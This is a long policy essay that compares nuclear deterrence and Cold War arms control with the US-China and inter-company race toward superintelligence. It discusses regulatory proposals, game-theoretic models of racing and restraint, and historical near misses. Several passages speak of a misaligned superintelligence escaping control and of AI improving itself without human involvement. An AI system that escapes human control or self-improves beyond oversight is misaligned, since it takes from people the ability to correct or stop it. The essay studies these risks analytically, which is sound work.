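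The Atomic Energy Act had addressed only part of this problem. It barred the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission from engaging in any other business, but not the nine part-time scientists on the Commission's General Advisory Committee, who received $50 for each day of meetings.

Wilson finds that the advisers always argued for more weapons research, which suited the organizations they represented. He thinks those organizations' interests influenced how the advisers reasoned about stability. They dismissed disarmament as impossible to verify and warned that if everyone disarmed, the first country to rearm would gain a great advantage.

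Amodei's case against a pause resembles the argument for rearmament. He thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. This position also suits his company. Convenient arguments can be sound, and the one for rearmament was not foolish, but someone with less to gain should check them.

Governments have more difficulty checking companies' claims about AI than they had checking claims about nuclear weapons. During the Cold War, the government could compare a contractor's claims with results from its own laboratories. A government that sees a new AI model for 30 days, and only if the company agrees, has much less to compare those claims with. Amodei's employer is at least well known, so his readers can allow for his financial interest, which the advisers Wilson describes did not make possible. Wilson suspects that Silicon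 Valley now supplies some of the most influential defense advisers, though he calls this a hunch and warns that it may take a future historian to uncover the evidence.

### Promises a government may not be able to keep

If the United States and China agreed not to train models beyond a certain size, the American president would be making a promise about privately owned data centers. Without a new law, keeping that promise would depend mostly on the companies' consent, and China would have good reason to ask what would happen if one of them refused.

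Relying on companies to consent to limits gets riskier as the number of companies grows. Ferguson estimates that there are about five serious American competitors, possibly as few as two and at most a dozen. If each of five companies had a 95% chance of keeping to a voluntary limit for a year, independently of the others, the chance that all five would do so would be about 77%. For twelve companies it would be 54%. In practice the chances are not independent, because companies watch one another. They might all keep to a public agreement for a while, then quickly abandon it once one company had broken it.

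The government also has to know what it is promising. According to the Modern War Institute article, Cold War arms control depended on detailed knowledge of each side's arsenal, whereas important advances in AI could now happen without the US government knowing. The article also warns that a company might refuse to share a technology during a crisis, or hack a foreign rival on its own initiative and help start a conflict.

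Private ownership also complicates deterrence. An attack on an American missile base is plainly an attack on the United States, but it is less clear how Washington would respond if a foreign government broke into an AI company's network or poisoned its data. The article suggests that the United States declare certain AI laboratories off limits. Such a declaration would matter especially if states adopted MAIM, the proposal to deter one another's AI projects by threatening sabotage.

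### Two races at once

Ferguson's main argument is that two barely controlled races are happening at once, one between companies and one between the United States and China. Each race gives participants in the other a reason to continue. Companies can resist regulation by pointing to China, and the US government can refuse to restrain companies because it wants them to beat China.

Leading the Future, a political fund supported by OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised more than $125 million in a year. It argued that AI rules would help China gain superiority. On November 30, according to VandeHei and Allen, Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. Brockman may have changed his mind, or he may distinguish between good rules and bad ones. Either way, any company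 that doesn't want to slow down can still use the fund's argument.

Cold War contractors also competed fiercely for work such as building the next missile. But the government decided how many missiles to buy, so the balance of power did not depend on what a company did after losing a contract. An AI company competes for customers worldwide, and it can change the balance of power between countries by releasing a model or publishing its weights.

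Ferguson compares the companies with the five Mafia families of New York in the 1950s and thinks a regulator could no more restrain them than the FBI could restrain the Mafia. The comparison is misleading because the Mafia hid its business, while AI companies have known addresses, enormous buildings and a constant need for electricity and permits. The American government has left them unrestrained mainly by choice, as Ferguson himself points out.

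He proposes ending the race between companies with a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. The companies would probably need the government's help, since competitors who agree to restrict what they sell can break antitrust law. The agreement would reduce misuse by criminals but do less to prevent loss of control, because a company could keep using a withheld model to develop the next one.

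To address the race between states, he suggests that the United States and China use their joint dominance to keep models as capable as Mythos from spreading, as the nuclear powers tried to do with the bomb from the late 1960s. He hopes that calmer relations between the superpowers would also make the companies less ruthless. Calmer relations would take away one of the companies' arguments against regulation, but the companies would still compete for customers.

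### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

The companies have at least said they want to slow down. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour span on September 12, 2026. Eleven weeks later, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

On November 30 Amodei published principles for legislation that would apply to every frontier company. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes all five:

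- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
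- A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps by making a company wait before using a much stronger model to develop later ones.
- The law would moderate how quickly capabilities advance across the industry.

The second and fourth principles would give the government some of the control over research that the Atomic Energy Act gave it, without public ownership. Amodei wants the rules to apply to everyone because a single company that ignored them could endanger the public. He would combine them with tighter controls on the chips and data centers available to China, so that American companies could slow down without losing their lead.

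Anthropic has already taken some of these steps. It postponed training its next model from November to January, and it now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on more capable ones. According to VandeHei and Allen, Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long. Competition is the obvious explanation for the difference, although a sceptic could say that Anthropic is asking others to accept a burden it has mostly avoided.

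Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, is such a sceptic. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he argued in September that companies need no permission from Washington to slow down. Anthropic's delay shows that he is right about a single company, but it does not resolve Amodei's worry about the others.

Sacks's more serious accusation is regulatory capture, in which an industry's established companies shape the rules to suit themselves. He calls audits and assessments "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but small companies cannot. If compliance cost $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it, and a company with $10 million would spend half.

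The usual answer is to exempt small developers, but people then disagree about where the exemption should end. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) describes a draft bill that would treat a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Sacks says Anthropic wrote the draft and that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He has a point about fixed thresholds. Ferguson mentions an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 12 to 16 months. At that rate, a training run at the threshold would cost one-thirteenth to one-thirty-second as much after five years, and many startups could afford it.

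Raising the threshold every year would protect the startups, but it would also exempt models as dangerous as today's frontier models. Better training methods could make a future model of the same size even more dangerous. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that people can download and customize. A fixed threshold makes sense if the danger depends on what a model can do, and a rising one makes sense if it depends mainly on how far the model is ahead of its competitors. The danger from bioweapons depends on what a model can do, since a model that can help someone make one does not become safer when its competitors improve.

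The charge fits some of Amodei's principles better than others. Mandatory audits do favor large companies. A waiting period mainly delays the leading company, which could well be Anthropic. An industry-wide limit on progress could either let weaker companies catch up or preserve the current ranking. The Atomic Energy Act dealt with a similar danger by requiring the Commission to refuse licenses, or attach conditions to them, if they might foster a monopoly. A law on AI could include the same requirement.

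### If the government took control

Companies control AI only as long as governments let them. According to the Modern War Institute article, President Lincoln took over the telegraph network and requisitioned railways during the Civil War, and the government took control of merchant shipping in the Second World War. The article says a president might use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to compel AI companies to support the military in a war with China.

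The Pentagon threatened to use that law in February 2026, in a dispute with Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth labeled it a risk to the military's supply chain, a label meant mainly for suppliers tied to foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic sued, and two courts reached different results in their first rulings.

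The company had tried to set conditions on how the military used its product, which no bomb contractor could have done under the 1946 Act. But the government could punish it heavily and turn to a competitor. The government also found it hard to stop using Claude immediately. Ferguson quotes a *Financial Times* report that describes Claude as part of the system that analyzed data for American operations in Iran, in the war that began just after the dispute. He thinks such reports exaggerate AI's contribution.

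The dispute also weakens the assumption that a government would be more cautious than a company, because the company wanted limits that the government wanted to remove.

Some people prefer a single state-controlled project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the US government would take charge of the most advanced AI by 2027 or 2028, because no startup could be trusted to handle superintelligence or protect it from spies. Later that year, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches or surpasses people at most tasks. A state project could end the race between American companies, improve security and give a president something to bargain with.

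Hendrycks and his co-authors object that China would see such a project as a bid for dominance and would try to match or disrupt it. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, argued in a 2024 essay that competing companies can check one another's power, and that a single project would remove that check and might leave a few officials in control of an overwhelmingly powerful technology. They were unsure whether it would even slow the race with China. Aschenbrenner's security argument is strong, but the government can require better security without owning the models.

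Some arrangements fall between public ownership and the present accord. The Modern War Institute article describes a proposal by Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre in which companies would give the government earlier access to their models and more information about them. In return, the companies might get intelligence about foreign threats, or federal sites with the power plants that large data centers need. This could give officials much of the knowledge they lack, but a company could still refuse an order to stop unless Congress also gave the government the power to enforce it.

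Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act within a year of Hiroshima, and few private owners stood to lose much from it. The Manhattan Project had been a government project from the start, and much of what the new Atomic Energy Commission acquired came from the Army. Congress might not be able to act as quickly on AI, because an equivalent law would have to overcome opposition from some of the richest companies in the world, and it would apply to products that their customers already use every day.

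## How stable was nuclear deterrence?

From about 1960, nuclear strategists judged weapons, war plans and treaties by whether they helped strategic stability, a balance in which neither side gains by striking first. Anyone hoping for a similar balance between AI powers needs to know what the nuclear balance depended on and how far it existed outside the strategists' models.

### Bombers that might not survive an attack

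RAND came to the problem by studying where the Air Force should base its bombers, work it began in 1951. Bases near the Soviet Union shortened the flight to the target and reduced the need for tanker aircraft, but they were also close to Soviet airfields. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) therefore also considered how far each base was from the places from which an enemy could attack it. Wohlstetter later estimated that the Soviet Union could hit nearby bases with 50 to 100 times the explosive power it could deliver at intercontinental range. In the early 1950s the Air Force decided to bring many bombers home and use the overseas bases mainly for refueling.

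The bases at home were also vulnerable. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) concluded that a well-planned surprise attack could prevent large-scale American retaliation. The bombers stood unsheltered on a few bases, the radar network had large gaps, and crews responded too slowly to a warning. Official war games had not revealed this because their designers fixed the amount of warning in advance and often had the imaginary Soviet bombers fly straight into American defenses they could have gone around.

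RAND recommended about fifty measures, including shelters, better radar coverage and spare airfields. They would cost about 5% of what the government already planned to spend on operating and defending the Strategic Air Command, the bomber force. Without them, adding bombers could make war with the Soviet Union more likely. "We would invite his attack," the analysts wrote. The Soviet Union would have a powerful reason to strike first if it could win no other way.

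Wohlstetter brought the argument to the public in his 1959 *Foreign Affairs* article "The Delicate Balance of Terror". He calculated that a squadron of heavy bombers, with its tankers and other equipment, might cost half a billion dollars over five years. A single Soviet missile costing about $16 million might destroy it on the ground. Some missiles would fail or miss, but the attacker would still spend no more than about a tenth as much as the defender, so the United States could not protect itself just by buying more bombers.

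He also doubted that fear of destruction would always restrain Soviet leaders. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered. If its leaders faced defeat in a smaller war, a revolt in Eastern Europe or what looked like an imminent American attack, they might decide that striking first was the smaller risk. RAND's 1956 study had cited the precedent of Pearl Harbor, which Japan attacked even though its planners put their chances of success at between 40 and 60%.

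### The fear of striking second

A country might also attack out of fear, even if it does not want war. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, imagines going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting a burglar who has one too. Both men would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other may be thinking the same. Schelling uses the story to explain the reciprocal fear of surprise attack between nuclear powers.

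He first modeled it as a game in which peace is worth 1 to each side and a war that both start at once is worth 0. A side that catches the other by surprise gets 0.5, and its victim gets −0.5. Even a successful surprise attack is therefore worth less than peace. The table compares this case with one in which both sides have protected their forces so well that a surprise attack succeeds only one time in ten. When it fails, the result is the same as in a war that both start at once.

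| | Vulnerable forces | Protected forces |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither side attacks** | 1 each | 1 each |
| **Both attack at once** | 0 each | 0 each |
| **Only one attacks** | Attacker 0.5, victim −0.5 | Attacker 0.05, victim −0.05 |

Suppose a leader believes there is a 60% chance that the other side is about to attack. If forces are vulnerable, waiting is worth 0.6 × (−0.5) + 0.4 × 1 = 0.1 and attacking is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the leader does better to attack, despite preferring peace. If forces are protected, waiting is worth 0.37 and attacking only 0.02. Waiting is better as long as the leader's estimate of the chance of attack is below 50% with vulnerable forces, or below 95% with protected ones.

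Protection can deter even a leader who would rather win a war than live in peace. If such a leader valued a surprise victory at 1.5, he or she would attack a vulnerable enemy that had no plans to attack. But if protection cut the chance of success to one in ten, the attack would be worth only 0.15, and peace would be the better choice.

Two new weapons offered this kind of protection. Polaris missiles traveled on submarines that could hide in the ocean. Minuteman missiles stood in hardened underground silos, far enough apart that an attacker would have to target each one separately.

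Some of Schelling's conclusions sound perverse. He thought each side should want the other's missiles to be safe, since an enemy that does not fear losing its missiles has less reason to fire first. He compared the superpowers to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. The US Navy had to search hard for ways to detect submarines, in case the Soviet Union found a way first, but Schelling thought Americans should perhaps hope that none existed.

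Schelling also showed that large arsenals could be safer than small ones. Suppose each attacking missile has a 50% chance of destroying its target, and the defender needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate. If the defender has 200 missiles, the attacker needs just over 200 to leave fewer than 100. Against 400 missiles it needs more than 800, and against 800 it needs more than 2,400. The attacker thus goes from needing about one missile for each of the defender's to needing about three, so cheating on an arms agreement would be harder if the agreed limits were high. He warned that the calculation was too simple to be a strong argument for an arms race.

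The game only partly captured the burglar story, because fear did not feed on itself. Either one side already had enough reason to attack or neither did. Schelling found the spiral he was looking for in a second model, based on warning systems. A more sensitive system misses fewer real attacks but more often mistakes birds for bombers, and a false alarm may set off a mistaken retaliation. If one side becomes more nervous and makes its system more sensitive, the other has more to fear and may do the same.

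In this model, the process settles down only if the two sides' reactions are weak enough. If each side's chance of attacking by mistake rises half as much as the other's, an initial rise of one percentage point on one side grows to about 1.3 points. If each rises nine-tenths as much, it grows to about 5.3 points. If each fully matches the other, nothing in the model stops the growth short of war.

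The worry was topical. *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson, 2019) recounts that by late 1957 the Strategic Air Command was placing up to a third of its bombers on fifteen-minute alert. In April 1958 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, complained about an American press report that bombers had taken off after radar operators mistook meteorites and birds for an attack. He asked what would happen if Soviet bombers also took off and the two fleets met over the Arctic.

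### What the balance required

These arguments, together with the way the superpowers actually behaved, suggest five conditions for a stable balance:

- Enough weapons had to survive a first strike. Schelling thought that 200 bombers safe from attack might be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10% chance of survival.
- The victim had to know whom to punish. A missile's path showed roughly where it had come from, and for most of the Cold War only one enemy could have launched a large attack. Schelling mentions work by Arthur Lee Burns on a third country that might start a war between two others with an attack of uncertain origin.
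- There had to be few players. Two rivals have one relationship to keep stable, while five have ten. Britain, France and China also built bombs, but the superpowers owned nearly all the weapons.
- Leaders had to be able to order retaliation after an attack and prevent a launch they had not ordered. Wohlstetter warned that this would be hardest with submarines and other mobile weapons, because an enemy could jam long-distance signals or destroy communication centers.
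- Both sides needed time to build all this without a war breaking out first.

A nuclear balance took more than twenty years to develop after Hiroshima. The United States had a monopoly from 1945 to 1949, and the first Soviet test did not create a balance because the Soviet Union at first had few bombs and no good way to deliver them to American cities. The first American Polaris submarine went on patrol in late 1960, and the first Minuteman missiles were ready in 1962. The Soviet Union did not have comparable submarines until the late 1960s.

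### The missile gap

American strategists also misjudged which side was in danger. In November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the Gaither Committee, a panel appointed by the National Security Council, warned that the United States could soon fall behind in missiles. Daniel Ellsberg later recalled that the Air Force and CIA had forecast several hundred Soviet intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961. He worked seventy-hour weeks in his first summer at RAND because he believed the United States was in a desperate race.

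New intelligence in 1961 showed there was no such race. According to Ellsberg, the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles, all unprotected and at a single site, while the United States had about forty. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had been bluffing when he said his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

The error does not refute Wohlstetter's reasoning. His warning about vulnerable bases applied to bomber as well as missile attacks, and it was sensible to prepare for what an enemy might build. But by the same reasoning, the Soviet Union had more to fear from a surprise attack in 1961, and the United States made the Soviet position worse by continuing to build missiles. By 1967 the Americans had more than a thousand intercontinental missiles. Most were Minutemen in hardened silos, so the false alarm also contributed to the funding of weapons that could survive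 an attack.

### Near misses in 1962 and 1983

On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine had lost contact with Moscow, and its captain thought a war might have begun. By several accounts, he ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, talked him out of it. President Kennedy later estimated that the odds of war during the crisis were between one in three and even.

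On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He was guessing, but he reasonably expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had apparently misled the satellites.

Petrov's reasoning gives some support to the theory of stability, because he recognized that a five-missile attack on a country that could retaliate with thousands of warheads made no sense. The submarine incident supports the critics. Hiding underwater protects a submarine from the enemy but also makes it hard for its own government to reach. B-59 was an attack submarine with no part in strategic retaliation, but missile submarines faced the same trade-off.

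Survivable forces should make false alarms less dangerous because leaders can wait to see whether an attack is real. Governments did not always take advantage of this. *Nuclear Weapons* (Shaw, 2026), a review of David Holloway's international history of the bomb, describes a Soviet dispute over whether to harden missile silos. Some officials wanted the missiles to survive an attack. Others thought hardening was unnecessary because the missiles would already be in the air when American warheads arrived. Launching that early depends on a correct warning, so it brings back much of the danger that survivable weapons were supposed to remove. The United States also kept the option of launching its silo-based missiles on warning.

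### Stability as a justification

The historian Benjamin Wilson doubts that the search for stability guided American policy as much as its advocates believed. He told the Harvard Gazette that in *Strange Stability* he found strategists applying the concept flexibly and sometimes inconsistently, often to justify policies they preferred for other reasons, including their ties to weapons makers.

His earlier article, "Keynes Goes Nuclear", traces the concept's origins. Schelling had trained as an economist in the 1940s, when he built models of how national income responds to changes in spending. His test for whether fear of attack would settle down was mathematically the same as his earlier test for the economy. Wilson finds that when Schelling introduced the idea in the spring of 1958, he knew little or nothing about RAND's work on protecting bombers. Wohlstetter, who had been recommending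 shelters and dispersal for years, added the phrase "a stable equilibrium" to a draft of his essay that September. By December Schelling was also arguing that a balance was stable if each side could retaliate after being attacked.

RAND's 1956 study had already called the possibility of protecting American bombers "the most important element of stability in the military situation". Wohlstetter's team had therefore connected protection with stability before Schelling's paper, though without his mathematics. This weakens Wilson's account of how the word "stability" entered Wohlstetter's thinking, but not his broader point that the strategists had chosen their policies before they had the theory.

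Wilson also gives an example of how flexible the word "stable" could be. In 1956 C. W. Sherwin described a "truly stable state" in which, by Wilson's account, one side's cities and forces were invulnerable and the enemy's were exposed. This would be unstable by Schelling's later test, because the protected side could gain by striking first.

Schelling himself gave advice that was hard to reconcile with stability. The historian Francis Gavin's *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (2026) discusses a paper that Schelling wrote for Kennedy during the Berlin crisis of 1961. Schelling recommended that if the United States used nuclear weapons to defend West Berlin, it should choose targets mainly to show Soviet leaders how close they were to a general war. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, saw that this could escalate. If the United States used three weapons, the Soviet Union might use six,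 and the United States would reply with twelve. At some point one side would give up on signaling and launch a full first strike.

In the same period, Schelling and Morton Halperin were writing about how arms control could prevent a war that neither superpower wanted. Gavin attributes the contradiction to American foreign policy. The United States had promised to defend allies, especially West Berlin, against larger conventional forces. Those promises were hard to keep if the United States accepted that each superpower could destroy the other, so its strategists looked for ways to make nuclear threats useful again. Shaw adds that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's standard of "assured destruction", the ability to destroy the Soviet Union in retaliation, never became the basis of American war plans.

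This history shows that the United States did not pursue stability consistently, but protected forces may still have made war less attractive. Schelling's argument for larger arsenals suited missile manufacturers, but its arithmetic is correct if its assumptions hold. Wilson concedes that the concept of stability may have encouraged policies that made a first strike less likely.

### When there was a balance

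The 81 years without nuclear war, which defenders of deterrence usually cite first, are weak evidence on their own because they may owe a good deal to luck. The reduced incentive to strike first is stronger evidence. In 1956 a surprise attack might have destroyed most of the American bomber force on the ground. By 1970 the Soviet Union could not have expected to find all the American missile submarines, and the United States faced a similar problem in attacking the Soviet Union. In 2013 Schelling called the policies that followed from this reasoning "sensible, simple, and effective".

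The same reasoning influenced the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the superpowers limited their defenses against missiles. With such defenses, a country that destroyed most of an enemy's missiles in a first strike might be able to shoot down the few that survived, which would restore some of the incentive to strike first.

The timing of the crises also fits the theory fairly well. The confrontations over Berlin and Cuba came before the Soviet Union had a secure second strike. But relations between the superpowers improved as their forces became more secure, so it is hard to tell how much the weapons contributed to the later calm.

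The United States and the Soviet Union arguably had a nuclear balance from about the late 1960s. Each could expect devastating retaliation if it attacked, even if the other had fewer missiles. The term does not fit the American monopoly of the 1940s, or the 1950s, when bombers on open airfields were tempting targets. Even then, the balance that emerged in the late 1960s discouraged deliberate attacks much better than it prevented accidental ones. Both sides also had to work constantly to maintain it, since more accurate missiles could threaten silos that had once been safe.

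## Why might a race to superintelligence have no stable balance?

During the Cold War, a country that held its fire kept its missiles and could use them if a rival attacked, but a country that stops work on superintelligence would have nothing similar in reserve. Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement, made this point in a tweet quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a blog post by a philosophy teacher. A state can build nuclear weapons without using them, but with advanced AI, Ash wrote, "making it and 'firing' it are the same action."

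Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that, without a threat of retaliation, fear of the technology would not stop the race. In Tan's argument, this holds even if there is a large danger that a misaligned superintelligence would destroy everyone, including the winner.

### Why a larger disaster might not slow the race

Tan, a finance scholar, imagines two countries that can each deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term usually means AI that matches people at most mental work, but Tan gives it the powers of superintelligence. The country that deploys first, the leader, pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* the system is safe and yields a prize *V*, of which the other country, the follower, gets a share *S*. If the system is not safe, each country suffers a disaster that costs it *D*. Their expected payoffs are:

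- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The follower loses as much in a disaster as the leader does, even though it has deployed nothing. The expected loss, (1 − π)*D*, therefore appears in both payoffs and cancels when a country compares them. If the follower gets less than half the prize, leading is better than following whenever the value of the prize, *V*, exceeds *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π). Tan calls this the preemption threshold, and it does not depend on *D*, the size of the loss.

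For deploying to be better than a world in which nobody deploys, *V* must exceed a separate threshold, (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π), which Tan calls the survival threshold. The table gives both thresholds when the winner takes everything (S = 0), deploying costs 10, and the system has an even chance of being safe.

| Cost of the disaster | Preemption threshold | Survival threshold | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
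| 100 | 20 | 120 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1,020 | 1,000 |

Suppose the prize is worth 60. If the loss from the disaster is 100, the leader's expected payoff is −30 and the follower's is −50. If the loss is 1,000, their expected payoffs are −480 and −500. In both cases, a country does 20 better by deploying than by letting its rival deploy, although both would be far better off if neither deployed.

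Tan calls the range between the thresholds the "suicide region" and concludes that it widens as the disaster gets worse. This is correct, but his paper does the subtraction the wrong way round. It subtracts the survival threshold from the preemption threshold, which gives a negative number that falls as *D* rises, although he says it increases. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* makes the same argument in plain language and describes the risk of extinction as a "cost of doing business" for states in such a race.

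The race is most dangerous when each side thinks it is the more careful one, though at least one of them must be wrong. Suppose a country gives its own system a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's 45%. If a disaster would mean a loss of 100, the country's preemption threshold falls from 20 to 10, and if the loss would be 200, the threshold falls to zero. So the worse the country expects a disaster to be, the sooner it deploys. Tan sees this reasoning in the public statements of Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. By the same arithmetic, a country that thought its rival was more careful would hold back, so accurate information about safety could help.

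### The same calculation for a nuclear attack

Tan compares this with a nuclear first strike. Here *π* is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate, and a country that waits survives, with a payoff of zero. Attacking is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D) / π. With the same numbers, this threshold is 120 if the loss from retaliation, D, is 100, and 1,020 if it is 1,000. A more destructive war is therefore harder to justify starting, as deterrence theory requires. Protecting weapons from attack also raises the threshold. If the enemy protects its forces so well that a first strike has only a 10% chance of success, the threshold for a loss of 100 rises from 120 to 1,000.

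The figures of 120 and 1,020 also appear in the table for AI, because the nuclear formula is the same as Tan's survival threshold when the winner takes everything. The only difference is that a country that waits is safe in the nuclear case but still faces the disaster in the AI case.

But Tan assumes that a nuclear power expects its enemy to stay at peace, while an AI power expects its rival to deploy. Schelling had shown that a nuclear power with vulnerable forces also does better to strike first if it thinks an attack is likely. So part of the contrast comes from these different assumptions.

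### If the rival might hold back

If a country were sure that its rival would wait as long as it did, waiting would be worth zero. It would then make no sense to risk disaster by deploying for a prize of 60, and a worse disaster would be a stronger deterrent.

Much less certainty is enough to justify waiting. Suppose the disaster would mean a loss of 1,000 and a country sees a 10% chance that its rival will hold back. Waiting is worth 0.9 × (−500) = −450, which is better than the −480 from deploying. With a prize of 60, the country should wait if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above 4%. If the disaster would mean a loss of only 100, that chance must be above 40%. So the worse the disaster, the less a country needs to trust its rival in order to wait, which is nearly the opposite of Tan's conclusion.

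Mutual restraint is harder with more competitors. If ten rivals each had an independent 50% chance of holding back, the chance of all ten doing so would be about one in a thousand. The prospect of disaster would then have almost no deterrent effect, as in Tan's model.

The cancellation also depends on the rival deploying immediately. Tan assumes that more time spent on safety research makes a safe system more likely. If research halved the remaining risk every seven years, one more year would reduce it from 50% to about 45%. With a disaster valued at −1,000, letting the rival win a year later would have an expected value of about −453, which is again better than deploying now.

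Tan answers that he is describing a race already under way, in which a country assumes its opponent will accelerate. This may fairly describe the last weeks before a deployment. It is less clearly true of the present, when the heads of the leading companies have endorsed a slower pace and Anthropic has postponed training a model. Neither step proves that a rival would wait at the critical moment, but in Tan's example a small chance that it would is enough.

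He accepts that good monitoring would change the result. A country that could verify that its rival was years from deploying would have no reason to deploy its own system before it was worth the risk. But near the end of the race, monitoring could also lead the country that was behind to deploy an unsafe system first, because it could see that its rival was about to win.

In her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which states cannot tell how far their rivals have got, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that speed is itself the problem, because competitors are already cutting corners on safety. Kreps's argument is stronger for the risk of war between states,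 but knowing a rival's progress does not make either side's system safe, so Brundage's is stronger for the risk of losing control of AI.

Tan also predicts that a limited AI accident would not slow the race, because it would change only people's estimate of *D*. But it would probably also lower their estimate of *π*, the chance that a system is safe, and *π* does affect the preemption threshold. If that estimate fell from 50% to 10%, the threshold in his example would rise from 20 to 100.

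### When restraint can last

Before Tan's revised paper appeared, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that restraint could be stable. In their model for RAND, two countries choose at the same time between a normal pace of development and a faster one with less attention to safety. One of them will develop AGI first. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss.

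Suppose coming first is worth 100 and coming second is worth 20. Each country has a 50% chance of coming first if both go at the same pace, and a country that accelerates alone has a 70% chance. The table shows one country's expected payoff when the shared loss is 30.

| | Rival keeps a normal pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country keeps a normal pace** | 60 | 14 |
| **Country accelerates** | 46 | 30 |

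If the rival accelerates, the country gains 16 by accelerating too. This is true for any shared loss, because the country suffers it either way, as in Tan's model. If the rival keeps a normal pace, accelerating would cause the loss, so the country does better to hold back. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are therefore both equilibria. With a shared loss of only 10, a country that accelerated alone would get 66, so mutual restraint would no longer be an equilibrium and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

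Abraham and colleagues summarize their result as a comparison between the risks of acceleration and the first-mover advantage, but their exact condition is easier to meet than this summary suggests. The shared loss has to exceed only the extra value a country can expect from accelerating alone. In this example, coming first is worth 80 more than coming second, and accelerating alone raises the country's chance of coming first by 20 percentage points, so the expected gain is 16.

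Abraham and colleagues then let the race run for many rounds, with some chance in each that AGI arrives. A country can now keep a normal pace and threaten to accelerate permanently if its rival accelerates. This works well if AGI is probably far off and both countries gain more in the meantime when both hold back than when both race. As AGI gets closer, fewer rounds remain to punish cheating, so the threat becomes less effective. The Cold War superpowers expected to deal with each other for decades and could punish a broken promise later, but an AI power that waited too long to respond might lose the chance.

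*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* was a reply to Ash, who had argued that deterrence could work only if the chance of catastrophe was "well north of 50%". According to the post, a mutual pause can be stable at a much lower risk if losing control is much worse than winning is good. The threshold is 50% if the loss from catastrophe equals the gain from winning, 10% if the loss is nine times the gain, and 1% if it is 99 times the gain. One commenter pointed out that some leaders might put an enormous value on winning because they expect superintelligence to save them from dying of old age. Such leaders would prefer a pause only at a much higher risk.

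According to the post, building the bomb was a prisoner's dilemma because each superpower was better off building it regardless of what the other did. Mutual restraint became possible only later, over whether to use it. If building superintelligence and using it are really the same act, any restraint has to come before it is built.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that accumulating risks could create conditions for cooperation. Countries may still fail to cooperate. In Abraham and colleagues' model, a race remains an equilibrium however severe the shared harm, so each side needs good evidence that the other is holding back.

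### A moratorium without trust

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) goes further and describes conditions under which a state would pause even if its rival raced. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe.

In their model, a safe win is worth 1 and a loss to a safe rival is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage. If the winning system escapes control, every state pays a cost *C*. The model gives a racing state's system a 15% chance of escaping control, based on surveys of experts, and a pausing state's system no chance. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with a low setting for technological uncertainty, the formulas give three results:

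- If *C* is below about 1.6, both states race.
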